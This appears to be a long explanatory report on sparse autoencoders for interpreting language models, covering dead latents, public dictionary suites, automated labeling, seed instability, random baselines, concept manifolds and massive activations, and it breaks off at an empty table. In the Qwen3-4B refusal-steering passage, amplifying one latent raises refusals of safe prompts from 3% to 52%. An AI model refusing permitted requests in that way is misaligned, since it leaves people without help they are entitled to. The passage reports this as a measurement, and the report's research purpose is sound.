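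However, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were alive. A latent counts as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training provides no signal for improving them. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures.

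To reduce the number of dead latents, they initialized each latent's detector to point in the same direction as its decoder column and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With these changes, they trained a 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of its latents were dead. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in the dictionary for Claude, which has more latents in total.

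The dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered, measured against a baseline of zeroed activations. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The first figure looks much better because a zeroed activation is a very easy baseline to beat.

They also measured how reconstruction improves with the number of latents n and the number active at once k. For GPT-4 they fitted

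FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The formula gives these values for the fraction of variance unexplained:

| Latents in the dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary sixteen times larger removes only about a sixth of the error. The last row comes from the formula's second term, which doesn't contain n, so extra latents can't reduce it. The researchers hadn't expected this remainder, and suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse sum of directions doesn't capture well.

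The formula can't hold at every size, because a large enough dictionary could assign a latent to every possible activation. One active latent would then reconstruct each activation perfectly, but the dictionary would reveal no structure. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity is therefore not always progress towards the supporters' goal.

The researchers also tested the latents more directly by measuring how well the best single latent could perform each of 61 simple classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. Larger dictionaries generally did better, although the autoencoders were not trained on these tasks. The latents also outperformed individual entries of the raw activation, but this is a fairly weak comparison if concepts are directions that span many entries.

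These results support the first half of the case, that dictionaries find recognisable concepts and bigger ones generally find more. But McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some concepts that wider SAEs capture. If each increase in width adds new entries, auditors can't tell from the dictionary alone whether it is complete. Completeness is also harder to reach for more capable models, since larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries for the same reconstruction error.

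### The dictionaries available now

These dictionaries are expensive to train, so much research relies on ones that companies have published. Three recent suites cover two families of open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They promised to release it within months.

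| Suite | Language models | Latents per dictionary | Active per token | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope, by Deng and colleagues | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, by He and colleagues | Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | JumpReLU |

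Even the largest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope are much smaller than the 2024 dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4, but the two suites cover far more of each network. Templeton and colleagues studied one layer of Claude, while both suites have a dictionary for every layer of every model they include. Gemma Scope 2 has million-latent dictionaries for only four layers per model.

The suites also differ in which version of the model they describe. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. He and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to what people use, but collected the activations on educational web pages. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained the dictionaries first on ordinary text and then on the models' own replies to user prompts.

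The fidelity graphs in McDougall et al. and He et al. both show the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. On Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The extra latents apparently carried information that accounted for little variance but that the model used.

More active latents also make each activation harder to read. An auditor can read the whole description of a token at a glance when 10 latents are active, but probably not when 150 are. It is less clear whether individual latents become harder to interpret. In the OpenAI experiments, latents became harder to describe with simple word patterns as more were active, but McDougall and colleagues found no significant effect on how well a language model could describe them.

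They also noticed that rarely active latents tended to be easier to interpret, and added a penalty that eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This makes the dictionary easier to interpret but may hide real structure in the activations. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied such frequently active latents in the earlier model Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions these latents covered from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no frequently active latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE did learn frequently active ones.

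So frequent latents reflect something in the network's activations and are not just a training fault. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, which a model might need at every token. If the same is true of Gemma 3, a penalty on frequent latents doesn't remove these signals from the network, so they must end up in the residual or be split across other latents.

He and colleagues used their suite to test whether a single latent can control refusal. To choose the latent, they identified those active on a sample refusal and tried each in turn. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, strengthening the chosen latent in Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 69% to 95%, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. Strengthening a randomly chosen latent cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 2%, which shows that the choice of latent matters. The drop probably also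 shows that the intervention was damaging the model, because the researchers counted any answer without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as compliance, even nonsense.

### From latents to labels

So far the auditor has a list of numbered directions, and someone has to find out what each one means. One set of Qwen-Scope dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter model has 80,000 latents at each of 64 layers, or about 5 million in total. At one minute per latent, one person working full-time would need more than 40 years to read them all.

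Researchers therefore use a language model to write the labels. In a typical example, *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small language model, and recorded the 16 contexts in which each of 36,864 latents was most active. They marked the tokens that activated each latent, showed the contexts to GPT5-mini and asked for a short description of what the latent captured.

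Many of the labels are clear enough, such as one for keyboard shortcuts. Others are hard to use. At least five latents have nearly interchangeable labels about decorative symbols that mark menus and lists. Another label is more like a list of examples than a concept, covering file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the active tokens with double angle brackets, and several labels also wrongly describe those brackets as part of the text. GPT5-mini seems to have treated the highlighting as something the latent responds to.

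Labels are a separate source of error because a latent can match a real concept and still be labeled wrongly. An auditor who searches five million labels for "deception" will miss a deception latent labeled "formal business correspondence". Labels based on the contexts where a latent activates most strongly also leave its weaker activations unexamined, and in the chemistry example the harmful request was the weaker signal.

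One way to check a label is to test whether it predicts when the latent is active. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model the label and a shuffled set of text sequences, and asked it to pick out the sequences that activated the latent. A good score shows that the label has some predictive value, but the label may still be much too broad, depending on which non-activating sequences the test includes.

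*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scored highly in an earlier automatic test. Suppose such a test uses 50 sequences that activate the latent and 50 random ones, none of which contains "stop". Predictions based on the label would be correct for all 100 sequences. But if the latent is active on only a tenth of all uses of "stop", they would be wrong for the other nine tenths.

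The label has perfect recall, since it covers every case in which the latent is active, but a precision of 10%. The same mistake could give an auditor the label "poison" for a latent that represents fictional poisonings. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because narrower latents are easier to label too broadly. A fairer test would include inactive sequences that resemble the active ones, but finding enough of them for millions of latents takes a lot of compute.

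Even a precise description of when a latent is active can leave out what it does. Sun and colleagues found latents that are hard to interpret from the text where they are active but have a clear effect on the output. One affects the probability of words that start with R. Others regulate how confident the model is in its next prediction.

Some latents may have no fixed meaning to label. Sun and colleagues studied pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions and take turns being active as a text changes topic. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

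They then strengthened one latent or the other while the model continued a text, and asked a language model which of the two topics the continuation matched. This judge rated 4% of the continuations unclear when it was shown examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents track whichever idea is currently active, though they can't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise. If they are right, a label written from one set of texts will be wrong on the next, even if the latent is real and the model uses it.

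## Are the extracted concepts the model's own?

A latent with a sensible label may represent one of the network's own concepts, but it may also reflect patterns in the training text or the SAE's random initialization. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by training the same SAE twice and by building SAEs that are deliberately partly random. The results were discouraging enough that some researchers now doubt that directions are the right unit of analysis, and one argues that individual neurons were mostly readable all along.

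### Two runs, two dictionaries

An SAE's starting weights depend on a random seed. If training finds the network's own concepts, a different seed should produce the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Llama-3-8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) and found that only about 30% of the latents recurred between two runs with different seeds.

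The other 70% could still be genuine. If the network represents more concepts than the dictionary can hold, and each run finds a random selection of them, a 30% overlap would mean that the network has about 3.3 times as many concepts as the dictionary has latents. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The true number of concepts would probably be higher, because both runs are more likely to find common concepts than rare ones. In this case an auditor could trust individual latents, but no single dictionary would be close to complete.

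Alternatively, the seed may only determine which of many equally good sets of directions training reaches. We would then learn little about the network from the unmatched latents. Massive activations (extreme values in a few entries of the vector) may be one reason the latents vary between seeds.

The extracted concepts depend on the size of the dictionary as well as the seed. In a wider dictionary, "Monday" might split into "Monday morning" and "Monday evening". The wider dictionary usually reconstructs the activations better, but that doesn't make its concepts the network's own. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) reaches this conclusion.

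### Recovering directions that are known in advance

Seed comparisons can show that two dictionaries disagree, but not which of them is right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem with their synthetic data, where the 3,200 true directions are known. About 20 directions were active at a time, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which is more help than anyone has with a real network. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

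TopK recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies more realistic, so that some directions were active on about one input in 16 and others on as few as one in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

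An SAE can recover this few directions and still get a decent reconstruction score because some directions appear far more often than others. In this distribution, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE could therefore miss more than half of the directions but little more than 1% of their appearances, and finding the rest would barely reduce its squared error.

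The directions in this experiment were random and activated independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated concepts. TopK again did best, and the other designs again explained much of the variance but recovered the concepts poorly. These results don't measure what share of real concepts an SAE finds, but they do show that a reconstruction score of 70 or 80% isn't enough to establish that it has found them, even if the activations really are sparse sums of directions.

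### SAEs made partly of random numbers

On a real network, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether a language model can describe the latents or whether one latent can identify a concept. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would do on these tests if it had been prevented from learning properly. They trained three handicapped versions:

- The *frozen decoder* has random latent directions that never change. Training can adjust only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active.
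- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- The *frozen encoder* has random detectors. Training can adjust only their thresholds and the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had about 74,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

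One test measured how well the single best latent identified concepts such as sentiment, profession or programming language, where guessing would score 0.50. Another test tried to edit facts. Given a sentence about Paris, it replaced some latent strengths with those for Tokyo, using a learned rule to choose which ones. A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

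These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at the earlier Gemma layer, with about 160 latents active per token:

| Version | Variance explained | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also used GPT-4o-mini to describe the latents and to test whether the descriptions predicted when the latents were active. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Some soft-frozen latents seemed to represent quite abstract concepts, such as expressions about future deadlines.

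Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. This is too strong, partly because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test. The frozen decoder comes closest at identifying concepts and the soft-frozen decoder at editing facts, but each is much worse at the other task. They also ran 30 statistical comparisons per test, with three seeds for each SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for identifying concepts and 20 for editing facts.

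The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves room to learn a good deal about the network. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true concept, but a latent can be strongly similar to a concept without reaching that threshold.

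More importantly, an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn *when* each latent should be active, and the description and identification tests depend only on that. The relevant baseline for these tests is the frozen encoder, which did noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. But at identifying concepts, its random detectors still closed more than 60% of the gap between guessing and the trained SAE's score. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track sentiment or a programming language by chance.

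So a good label or a successful edit is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the tests barely distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. At the later Gemma layer and on Llama, every version scored between about 0.48 and 0.53 at editing facts, whether it was trained or almost entirely random. TopK had an advantage on artificial data, but its frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines.

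Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that SAEs produce interpretable latents even for transformers with random weights. This may be because text has sparse, recurring properties, and random weights preserve some of that structure. A latent can therefore describe the input well without reflecting anything the network learned.

Dictionaries pass some tests of this kind. In the chess study, dictionaries for the trained network had much better coverage than those for a network with random weights. Sun and colleagues' removal experiment is also better evidence than a label, because it shows that frequently active latents depend on specific structure in the activations.

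### When a concept is a curve

The tests so far assume that any concept the network has is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this is often wrong. Concepts such as temperature, colour and the day of the week take many related values, and we might expect a network to put similar values close together. The activations would then lie along a line, a circle or a more complicated surface. Bhalla and colleagues call such a shape a concept manifold. On this view, an activation is still a sum, but each term is a point on one of these shapes instead of a multiple of a fixed direction.

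When prompts varied mainly in one concept, the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B formed a shape that depended on the concept. For example, 420 prompts gave different times on different days of the week, and PCA showed that their activations formed a circle. Temperatures formed a line, years a helix, and colours a curved surface with hue running around it.

A shape in a PCA plot may have no effect on the network, so Bhalla and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They moved the activation for one prompt along the path between the average positions for neighbouring days, and the model's predictions shifted smoothly from Wednesday to Thursday. Temperature words and colour names shifted in a similar way. The network seems to respond to positions between the familiar values. They don't claim that networks in general are built from manifolds, and they describe their use of the word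 as partly "hope".

Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* shows how treating a curve as a straight direction can go wrong. (Goodfire is an interpretability company where many of Bhalla's co-authors work.) In a simple model of a car moving through a hilly landscape, pushing the activation in a straight line from one position to another produced garbled output along the way. Sometimes the line crossed the activation for an unrelated position, and the car jumped there.

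If a model's activations for the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. An activation halfway along the straight line between them is only 22% as far from the centre as the activation for a real day. Steering along a straight line has worked well for refusal, but refusal may be closer to an on-off concept with no intermediate values.

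### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE can represent the circle of days in several ways. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and its centre is at (2, 2), so that each day is at

(2 + cos θ, 2 + sin θ)

with Monday at an angle of 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 and Wednesday at about 103. Monday is then (3, 2) and Wednesday is (1.78, 2.97).

*Capture* means that a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole shape. Here two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), would be enough. Both are active on every day, and their strengths together give the position on the circle. This description is efficient, but neither latent means anything by itself. Someone who labelled them from their strongest activations would wrongly call them "Monday" and "Wednesday".

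*Tiling* means that different latents cover different parts of the shape. In the cleanest case, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, each day has its own latent and only one is active at a time. These latents are easy to label, but a list of them doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, or that the days form a circle.

*Dilution* is a less tidy form of tiling. One latent might cover Monday to Wednesday, another Tuesday and Thursday, and a third the weekend and Friday evening. Several latents are active for any given day, and they partly duplicate one another. Together they can preserve the circle almost perfectly, but no small group of them is enough to do so, and their individual labels are confusing.

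Training an SAE for sparsity discourages capture. To rebuild Monday, the two capturing latents need strengths of 3 and 2, a total of 5. A latent pointing straight at Monday needs a strength of 3.61, so it incurs a smaller L1 penalty. TopK also favours a dedicated latent, because it uses one of the k places instead of two. A wider dictionary has room for more of these specialised latents, which may explain splitting. If so, "Monday morning" and "Monday evening" are neighbouring parts of a curve that the SAE has divided more finely, and it may be a mistake to ask which division is the network's own.

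Bhalla and colleagues also worked out when capture is possible. Let k be the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the shape. A circle has k = 2 because it lies in a plane, even though a single angle specifies a position on it. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, measured as the absolute value of their cosine similarity. Their theorem guarantees capture if the dictionary contains k directions that span exactly the right space, the reconstruction error is small, and

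μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

For a circle this means an overlap below 1/3, so any two directions must be at least about 70 degrees apart. For a sphere or a helix, where k = 3, the limit is 1/5.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that violates it may still capture some shapes. But it is strict because it applies to every pair of directions in the dictionary, and a dictionary that has begun to split concepts will violate it. In the example, latents pointing at Monday and Tuesday have an overlap of 0.97. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder, which selects latents one at a time and can give them negative strengths. An ordinary SAE with a ReLU can't do that. If the circle were centred on the origin, such an SAE would need at least three latents to cover it.

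### What SAEs do in practice

To see which of these happens, Bhalla and colleagues first used artificial data in which they knew every shape. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they kept only as many latents as the shape has dimensions and checked how well these rebuilt the shape's contribution.

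Capture was best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes had to share latents when there were too few, while having many meant that redundant latents were active at every point and each became less specific, an effect called dilution. Allowing more active latents, the usual way to improve reconstruction, can therefore make the shapes harder to recognise.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained roughly 85% of the variance or more. SAEs of every design preserved the shapes but spread them over many partly redundant latents. The variance explained for a shape kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the shape's dimension, so no compact group of latents captured it.

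Some of these latents are still quite easy to interpret. On the helix of years, most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. A sceptic might say that digit and decade describe a year well, and that the network might use them too. The steering experiments show that the network responds to positions along the curve, but they don't rule out that it also uses digits separately.

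PCA displayed the shapes much better, needing only a few components for each. This doesn't make it a substitute for a dictionary, because the researchers had already chosen prompts in which little else varied. The persona studies had a similar advantage because they started with lists of characters. An SAE has to find the days of the week among everything else in ordinary text, without such help.

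Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the shapes from an SAE without choosing the concepts first, by grouping latents according to when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over every pair of latents. The h terms account for how often each latent is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the connection that remains between two latents after controlling for all the others. A positive J means that the two tend to be active together, as in capture, while a negative J means that they tend not to be, as would happen with separate "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents. A strong connection of either sign suggests that the latents belong to the same shape.

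Bhalla and colleagues' method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias in a BatchTopK SAE. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracked how imprecise a scientific measurement was. Some earlier researchers had grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. That worked poorly in a test on three known concepts, as one would expect, because two latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues still call their method a workaround, since dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative connections that is hard to sort into groups.

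### Whether curves explain the instability

If concepts are curves, two dictionaries can share almost no latents and still reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose hue lies on a circle around the origin, and one training run learns four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Any hue is a sum of at most two of them with positive strengths, so the reconstruction is perfect. Another run learns latents at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, which also reconstruct every hue perfectly. The closest latents in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If a match requires 0.8, none of the latents recur, although both dictionaries represent the same plane.

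Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their SAEs for Llama. The latents' directions matched poorly between SAEs, and their activity on random text matched only slightly better. But on the prompts for a particular shape, such as the days of the week, the points were arranged very similarly across SAEs. They conclude that the shapes are stable even though the individual latents aren't.

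This agreement is encouraging, but it's weaker support for SAEs than it seems. Any SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve the arrangement of the points, as Bhalla and colleagues note. So the SAEs might agree only because they all reconstruct the same activations. An independent test would first identify groups of latents in each dictionary without using the known concepts, then check whether the groups recur across dictionaries.

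We also don't know how many of the unstable latents belong to curves. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that latents could also be unstable because training barely moves many of them from their random starting points. One of their SAEs explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when most of its directions had hardly changed, and 86% at the end. If many latents keep a large random component, different seeds will produce different dictionaries whatever shape the concepts have. Both explanations could be true. An auditor can still use an unstable latent that covers part of a real curve, but not one that mostly reflects its starting point, and can't distinguish the two by comparing seeds alone.

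### Are the neurons already readable?

Nick Cammarata, another Goodfire researcher, thinks we may not need a dictionary at all. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers overestimated superposition. He co-authored an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers that helped establish the view he now rejects.

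Neurons have an advantage over SAE latents as candidates for the network's own concepts. The network applies its nonlinear operations to each neuron separately, so neurons are part of how it computes rather than one of many equivalent ways to rewrite an activation. Finding them also doesn't require training a second network, which avoids an SAE's reconstruction error and the disagreement between SAE training runs.

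The old argument against interpreting individual neurons was that most respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that the network packs concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

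Cammarata uses the term recursive generalisation for the pattern in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. In an example from the essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

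The figures behind the general claim come from audits of two language models:

| Model | What Cammarata examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | All 307,200 neurons, with the automated tools of the time | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons, with modern AI tools | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | A preliminary audit of neuron "poles" | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained |

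A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. thezvi also quotes him as saying he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The problem with the GPT-2 figure is deciding what counts as one meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way for a random sample of 500. thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different models. Even the two GPT-2 figures come from different tools and criteria. Counting poles separately could also raise the score, because a neuron whose positive side tracked one concept and whose negative side tracked an unrelated one would count as two readable poles.

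Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The definition matters for oversight. The "iy" neuron's history may explain how "iy" and "do it yourself" came to share it, but someone who sees that the neuron is active still can't tell which of them is present. Polysemantic neurons pose this practical problem even when their meanings are related.

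The descriptions may also name themes that aren't there. A capable language model can probably suggest a theme that connects almost any set of texts, and in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, about 30% of the latents with random detectors had descriptions that scored above 0.7. A convincing audit would put random directions through the same process as the neurons and test whether each description predicts its neuron's activity on new text, including weak activations. IBTimes UK reports that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and that a technical companion paper is still to come.

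Even if most neurons are readable, dictionaries may still add something. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of the classifier that contains the cat-and-car neuron. The SAE features included curve detectors that weren't apparent in individual neurons and filled gaps in a known family. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific parts. The curve detector family covers different orientations, so it resembles the tiling of a circle that Bhalla and colleagues describe.

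The two views from Goodfire concern different parts of a network, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bhalla and colleagues studied the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, while the neurons in Cammarata's audits are units inside the layers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools. For the residual stream, he favours methods that find small subspaces. In one vision model, such a subspace had a few dimensions for "rabbit", with the ears in one place and the face in another. He considers the layers that contain the neurons fairly sparse and tractable already.

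Nanda also objects that knowing what each neuron does in isolation doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons work together. This objection would apply even if Cammarata's figures were exactly right. In Hindustan Times's example, the neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

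Cammarata thinks each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each answer in a crossword limits the words that cross it. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network than to extract one vague concept such as "deception" from it. He expects deception to consist of smaller parts that researchers won't recognise until they look. He goes further and suggests that reading the network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this highly speculative.

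## Does a good reconstruction score mean the model behaves the same?

A dictionary whose latents aren't the network's own concepts could still be useful to an overseer if the network behaved the same when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. A high variance-explained score doesn't guarantee this, though researchers often cite it as a sign that the behavior would be the same. A few extreme values can account for nearly all of the variance, and a network can be far more sensitive to some errors than to others.

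### One direction with nearly all the variance

*Massive activations* are extreme values that occur at only a few token positions, often the first, and may make latents vary between seeds. Their size can be almost independent of the text. Early layers produce them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan measured the effect on the middle layers of ten models and found that the first principal component held between 70% of the variance (in Gemma 2 9B) and 99.9% (in Qwen-2.5-7B).

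An SAE learns to rebuild this component almost perfectly, because any error along it would dominate the squared error. Delisle and Tan call the variance in all other directions the content variance. To find out how much of it an SAE misses, we can split the total error into the part along the dominant component and the part perpendicular to it. If w is the component's share of the variance, then

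FVU = w × FVU(component) + (1 − w) × FVU(content)

In their SAEs, the error along the component made up less than 0.3% of the total, so we can ignore it:

FVU(content) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

If w is 0.97 and the reported FVU is 0.4%, the content FVU is 0.004 / 0.03, or about 13%. These are roughly the figures for GPT-2, so an SAE with a score of 99.6% misses about an eighth of the content. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model that Delisle and Tan measured. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is so close to 1 that the content error is about 890 times the reported error. This is why the SAEs described earlier could explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss 33% of the content.

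These SAEs reconstructed the content better than PCA with 64 components. They were small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger ones may well miss less. But the correction is arithmetic and applies to a dictionary of any size if the SAE reconstructs the dominant component well.

### Important latents that do not recur

Researchers often rank latents by importance, measured by how much the network's prediction error rises when one latent's strength is set to zero in the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan found that in seven of their ten models, the most important latents did not recur reliably between training runs, even though the network seems to depend on them. Delisle and Tan counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in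 a run with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the dominant direction be (1, 0, 0) and the activation (60, 0, 0). One run might learn two latents,

(0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0)

Suppose one run learns the latents (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). With a strength of 50 each, they add up to (60, 0, 0), because the middle entries cancel. Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which give the same sum at the same strengths. Each latent from the first run has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each latent from the second, so none of them match.

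Removing the latent (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes the reconstruction to (30, −40, 0). The second entry was originally zero, so the −40 is a large error and may do a lot of damage. The latent therefore looks important, but only because it was cancelling its partner's error. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each latent's contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent.

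TopK SAEs allow this because they don't penalise the strength of latents. The pair in the example has a total strength of 100, while a single latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) would need only 60, so an L1 penalty would favour the single latent. Designers dropped that penalty because it caused shrinkage, but dropping it seems to have made the latents somewhat less stable. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%.

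Their main repair keeps the TopK design. They remove the dominant component from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the activation to the rest of the network. In the affected models, the recurrence rate of the top 50 latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The content error fell by up to 34%, and the damage to the network's predictions by up to 44%. Anyone using an existing SAE can get similar recurrence without retraining by leaving out of the ranking any latents that partly align with the dominant component, which are at most 4% of live latents.

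The repair makes the importance ranking more trustworthy but does little to improve the dictionary as a whole. Between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred after the repair, about the same as before. Accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top-ranked latents. Correcting the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, but only to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

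### Which public dictionaries are affected

Delisle and Tan also compared content error with total error in dictionaries that other groups had released:

| Public dictionaries | Median content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|
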